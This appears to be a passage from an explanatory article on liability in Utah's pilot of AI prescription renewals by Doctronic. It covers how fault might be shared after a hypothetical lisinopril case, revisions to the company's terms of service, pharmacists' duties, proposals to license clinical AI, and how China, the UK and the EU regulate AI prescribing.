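Doctronic would probably reply that a careful doctor with the same information would have renewed the drug too. It could cite the state's May 2026 memorandum on how little review many ordinary renewals get, as well as high agreement rates between the AI and physicians. But the state acknowledges in the same memorandum that dispensing data can fail to show that a drug was stopped, so after May the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen this kind of harm.

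She might also sue over a defective product, which would shift attention from the company's conduct to the software. American courts have disagreed over whether software counts as a product, so this claim is less certain.

**The named prescriber** may have to answer in a malpractice lawsuit for a renewal decision they never saw, because the terms of service treat the renewal as that physician's practice of medicine. Under the state's waiver, however, the licensing division won't discipline the physician merely for lending their name to it.

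**The reviewing physician** looks at the case after the renewal. The patient may have a claim if that review took place before she fell ill and the physician missed a warning in her answers. In this example there was no warning, and even a perfect review of the same information would have approved the renewal. She would therefore struggle to prove that the lack of advance review caused her injury, even though critics worry most about losing that review. A claim about the missing hospital record looks stronger.

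**The hospital** stopped the drug but sent the pharmacy no cancellation, so Doctronic would certainly blame it for part of the harm.

**The state** faces little financial risk. Utah law generally protects it from negligence claims over decisions to grant or refuse licences and similar permissions. Doctronic has also agreed to cover any claims against the AI office and the licensing division that arise from its work under the waiver. The state remains politically accountable, and it can end the pilot.

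**The patient** could be partly to blame for not mentioning her hospital stay, but the case against her is weak because she honestly answered a badly worded question.

Utah law divides fault by percentage, and each defendant pays only its own share. If a single court put 50% on Doctronic, 35% on the hospital and 15% on the patient, she would receive $85,000. But her contract sends disputes with Doctronic to private arbitration, while the hospital isn't a party to that contract and she would sue it in court. Suppose the arbitrator puts 60% on the hospital and 25% on Doctronic, and the court does the reverse. She then collects $25,000 from each, or $50,000 in all, because each defendant has successfully blamed the other. (The terms choose New York law, so the parties might even dispute which state's rules on shared fault apply.)

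Patients could also have difficulty getting evidence. Utah's telehealth law normally requires a provider to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but the state's agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this. The company must log every decision and federal privacy law still applies, so the information should exist. The agreement would be fairer to patients if it gave them a direct right to the log of their own prescription renewal.

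### The terms that Utah wanted changed

When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms tried to rule out most of these claims. In a March article in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello questioned who would be accountable for errors when the company's terms disclaimed liability for the system. She also warned that no independent evaluation was planned.

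In May the state's AI office objected to the terms too. It reasoned that a company whose AI helps to issue prescriptions is in effect exercising clinical judgement, and should face malpractice claims as a doctor would. The terms have since changed:

| Original term | What the AI office asked for in May 2026 | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Remove it and put nothing in its place | Removed |
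| The service creates no doctor–patient relationship | Delete this for renewals | The patient has a relationship with the named physician |
| Damages limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Lift the limit for renewals | Lifted, but replaced by a limit equal to the available insurance |
| Related disclaimers about relying on the service | Make comparable changes | Most now apply only to the free chatbot |

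The old limit was effectively $200 for everyone, because at $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months for the fees to exceed it. An earlier revision of Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, from June 2026, already contained the main changes, so the company seems to have acted within about two months of the memorandum.

The new limit is a large improvement, but patients can't tell how large. Press reports at the launch described malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself. The terms mention "professional and technology liability insurance" but don't say how much it covers, and the state's contract requires adequate financial resources without setting a minimum level of cover.

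The wording also limits the company's "aggregate liability" for claims about renewals, which could mean that patients harmed by the same fault have to share a single limited sum. Suppose the policy pays at most $3 million in total and a software error injures 30 people, each with losses of $500,000. Each would receive about $100,000, a fifth of what they lost. A doctor's insurance can run out too, but one doctor is much less likely to injure 30 people through the same mistake. Courts might not enforce the limit, since the terms exempt from it any liability that the law doesn't allow a company to restrict, and American courts often refuse to enforce agreements in which patients give up claims for medical negligence in advance.

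Patients still give up most claims for indirect and punitive damages, and they can't bring a class action unless they opt out in time. The limit on class actions matters more for software than for a human prescriber, because software can make the same error with many patients, who would then benefit from suing together.

A patient can opt out of arbitration and the ban on class actions only by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. The letter must reject both, because the ban on class actions still applies to anyone who opts out of arbitration alone. Someone who receives a 90-day supply would have to send the letter before finishing a third of the tablets, probably long before any harm appeared.

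One change clearly favours patients, who no longer have to cover the company's costs in claims over renewals unless they knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information, or seriously broke the terms. An honest mistake about a hospital stay shouldn't make a patient liable for those costs, but letting an AI agent fill in the medical questions might, if the patient knew the answers were guesses.

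### The pharmacist's own duty

The waivers in Schedule A protect Doctronic and the clinicians it employs or contracts with, but not the independent pharmacist who dispenses the drug and had no part in negotiating the arrangement. Utah law shouldn't penalise that pharmacist merely because the renewal came from an AI, since the state has allowed the company to send it. But federal law treats a prescription drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded, so if Gerke's reading is right, both the pharmacist and the company could technically be liable. Prosecution seems very unlikely while the FDA isn't intervening.

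Pharmacists have their own duties even when a prescription is valid, such as the safety screening that federal rules require for Medicaid patients. For controlled drugs, which Doctronic can't renew, federal rules place a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist alongside the prescriber. In Great Britain, the General Pharmaceutical Council requires pharmacists to use their professional judgement, and its standards make no exception for prescriptions prepared by software.

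American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold pharmacists liable for correctly filling a valid prescription. They reason that the doctor knows the patient and has weighed the risks of the drug, so the pharmacist shouldn't have to second-guess that decision. But in *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy* (2008), the Utah Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim to proceed against a pharmacy accused of dispensing a drug after it had been withdrawn from the market.

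AI renewals weaken the reason for this protection. If the label shows that software issued the prescription and no physician saw it first, the pharmacist knows that no doctor has weighed the risks for this patient on this occasion. A court might then expect the pharmacist to ask more questions before dispensing it. The label makes patients safer by prompting those questions, but it could also move some of the legal risk onto the pharmacy, which earns no more for an AI renewal than for any other.

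In the lisinopril case, the pharmacist's best protection would be to ask the patient whether she has been in hospital and to record her answer. If she says yes, the pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who hears about a hospital stay and dispenses anyway would be much easier to sue than one who had no reason to suspect it.

### Could an AI hold a licence?

In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* essay *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Eric Bressman and colleagues argue for licensing clinical AI somewhat as states license clinicians, rather than continuing to waive rules written for people.

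Utah's pilots already resemble this in part. Each has a defined scope, a supervised period and, in principle, a test before it gains more independence. A full licence could add public standards for every company and a minimum level of insurance, which Doctronic's contract lacks. If each licence covered one version of the software and a fixed list of medicines, it could also address Mello's concern about companies that expand or alter an approved system without new scrutiny. Doctronic's founders would then have to apply again before moving from renewals to antibiotics.

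The comparison with doctors has limits, though. A medical licence works partly because doctors spend years earning it and fear losing it. Software can't be deterred this way, so the penalties would have to fall on the company and the people who run it. State licensing could also leave patients with 50 different sets of rules. About 40 states have already passed laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight. A federal licence would avoid this, but the federal government has traditionally left the licensing of clinicians to the states.

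Doctors' organisations mostly want a physician to stay in charge. Utah's medical board had asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. HealthDay reported that John Whyte of the American Medical Association told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI which practises on its own should be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he doubted it could meet them. His call for high standards is an argument for requiring a licence, and a good licensing test could check whether his doubt is justified.

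### How other countries draw the line

China has the clearest prohibition. The trial rules its National Health Commission issued in 2022 for internet-based care require the treating doctor to write the prescription personally and strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. They also bar AI software from replacing the doctor during the consultation. Chinese rules generally limit online treatment to follow-up care for common and chronic conditions, so the ban applies to much the same prescriptions that Utah has chosen to automate. The ban does not rule out software that checks what a doctor has prescribed, such as the language model that helped pharmacists at a Chinese hospital find inappropriate prescriptions.

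In the United Kingdom, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 require a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner" before a pharmacy can supply a prescription-only medicine. The term covers doctors, dentists and certain other professionals, including nurses and pharmacists who have qualified as prescribers. Software isn't on the list, so an AI can draft a prescription but a qualified person has to issue it. The rule doesn't determine how to assign blame when that person relies on a bad draft, and the British commission on AI in healthcare found that professionals still need clarity about responsibility.

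The European Union's directive on cross-border healthcare similarly defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is legally entitled to do so, and each country decides which professions qualify. An AI that recommends or decides on renewals would probably also be a medical device. Under the EU's device regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess devices in all these classes before they go on sale. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk. Its requirements for them, which take effect in stages, include effective human oversight.

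An injured patient may soon have an easier case in the EU than in Utah. A new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective. Under the directive, the woman in the lisinopril case would not have to argue that Doctronic's AI is a product, and the company could not use its terms of service to limit its liability to her.
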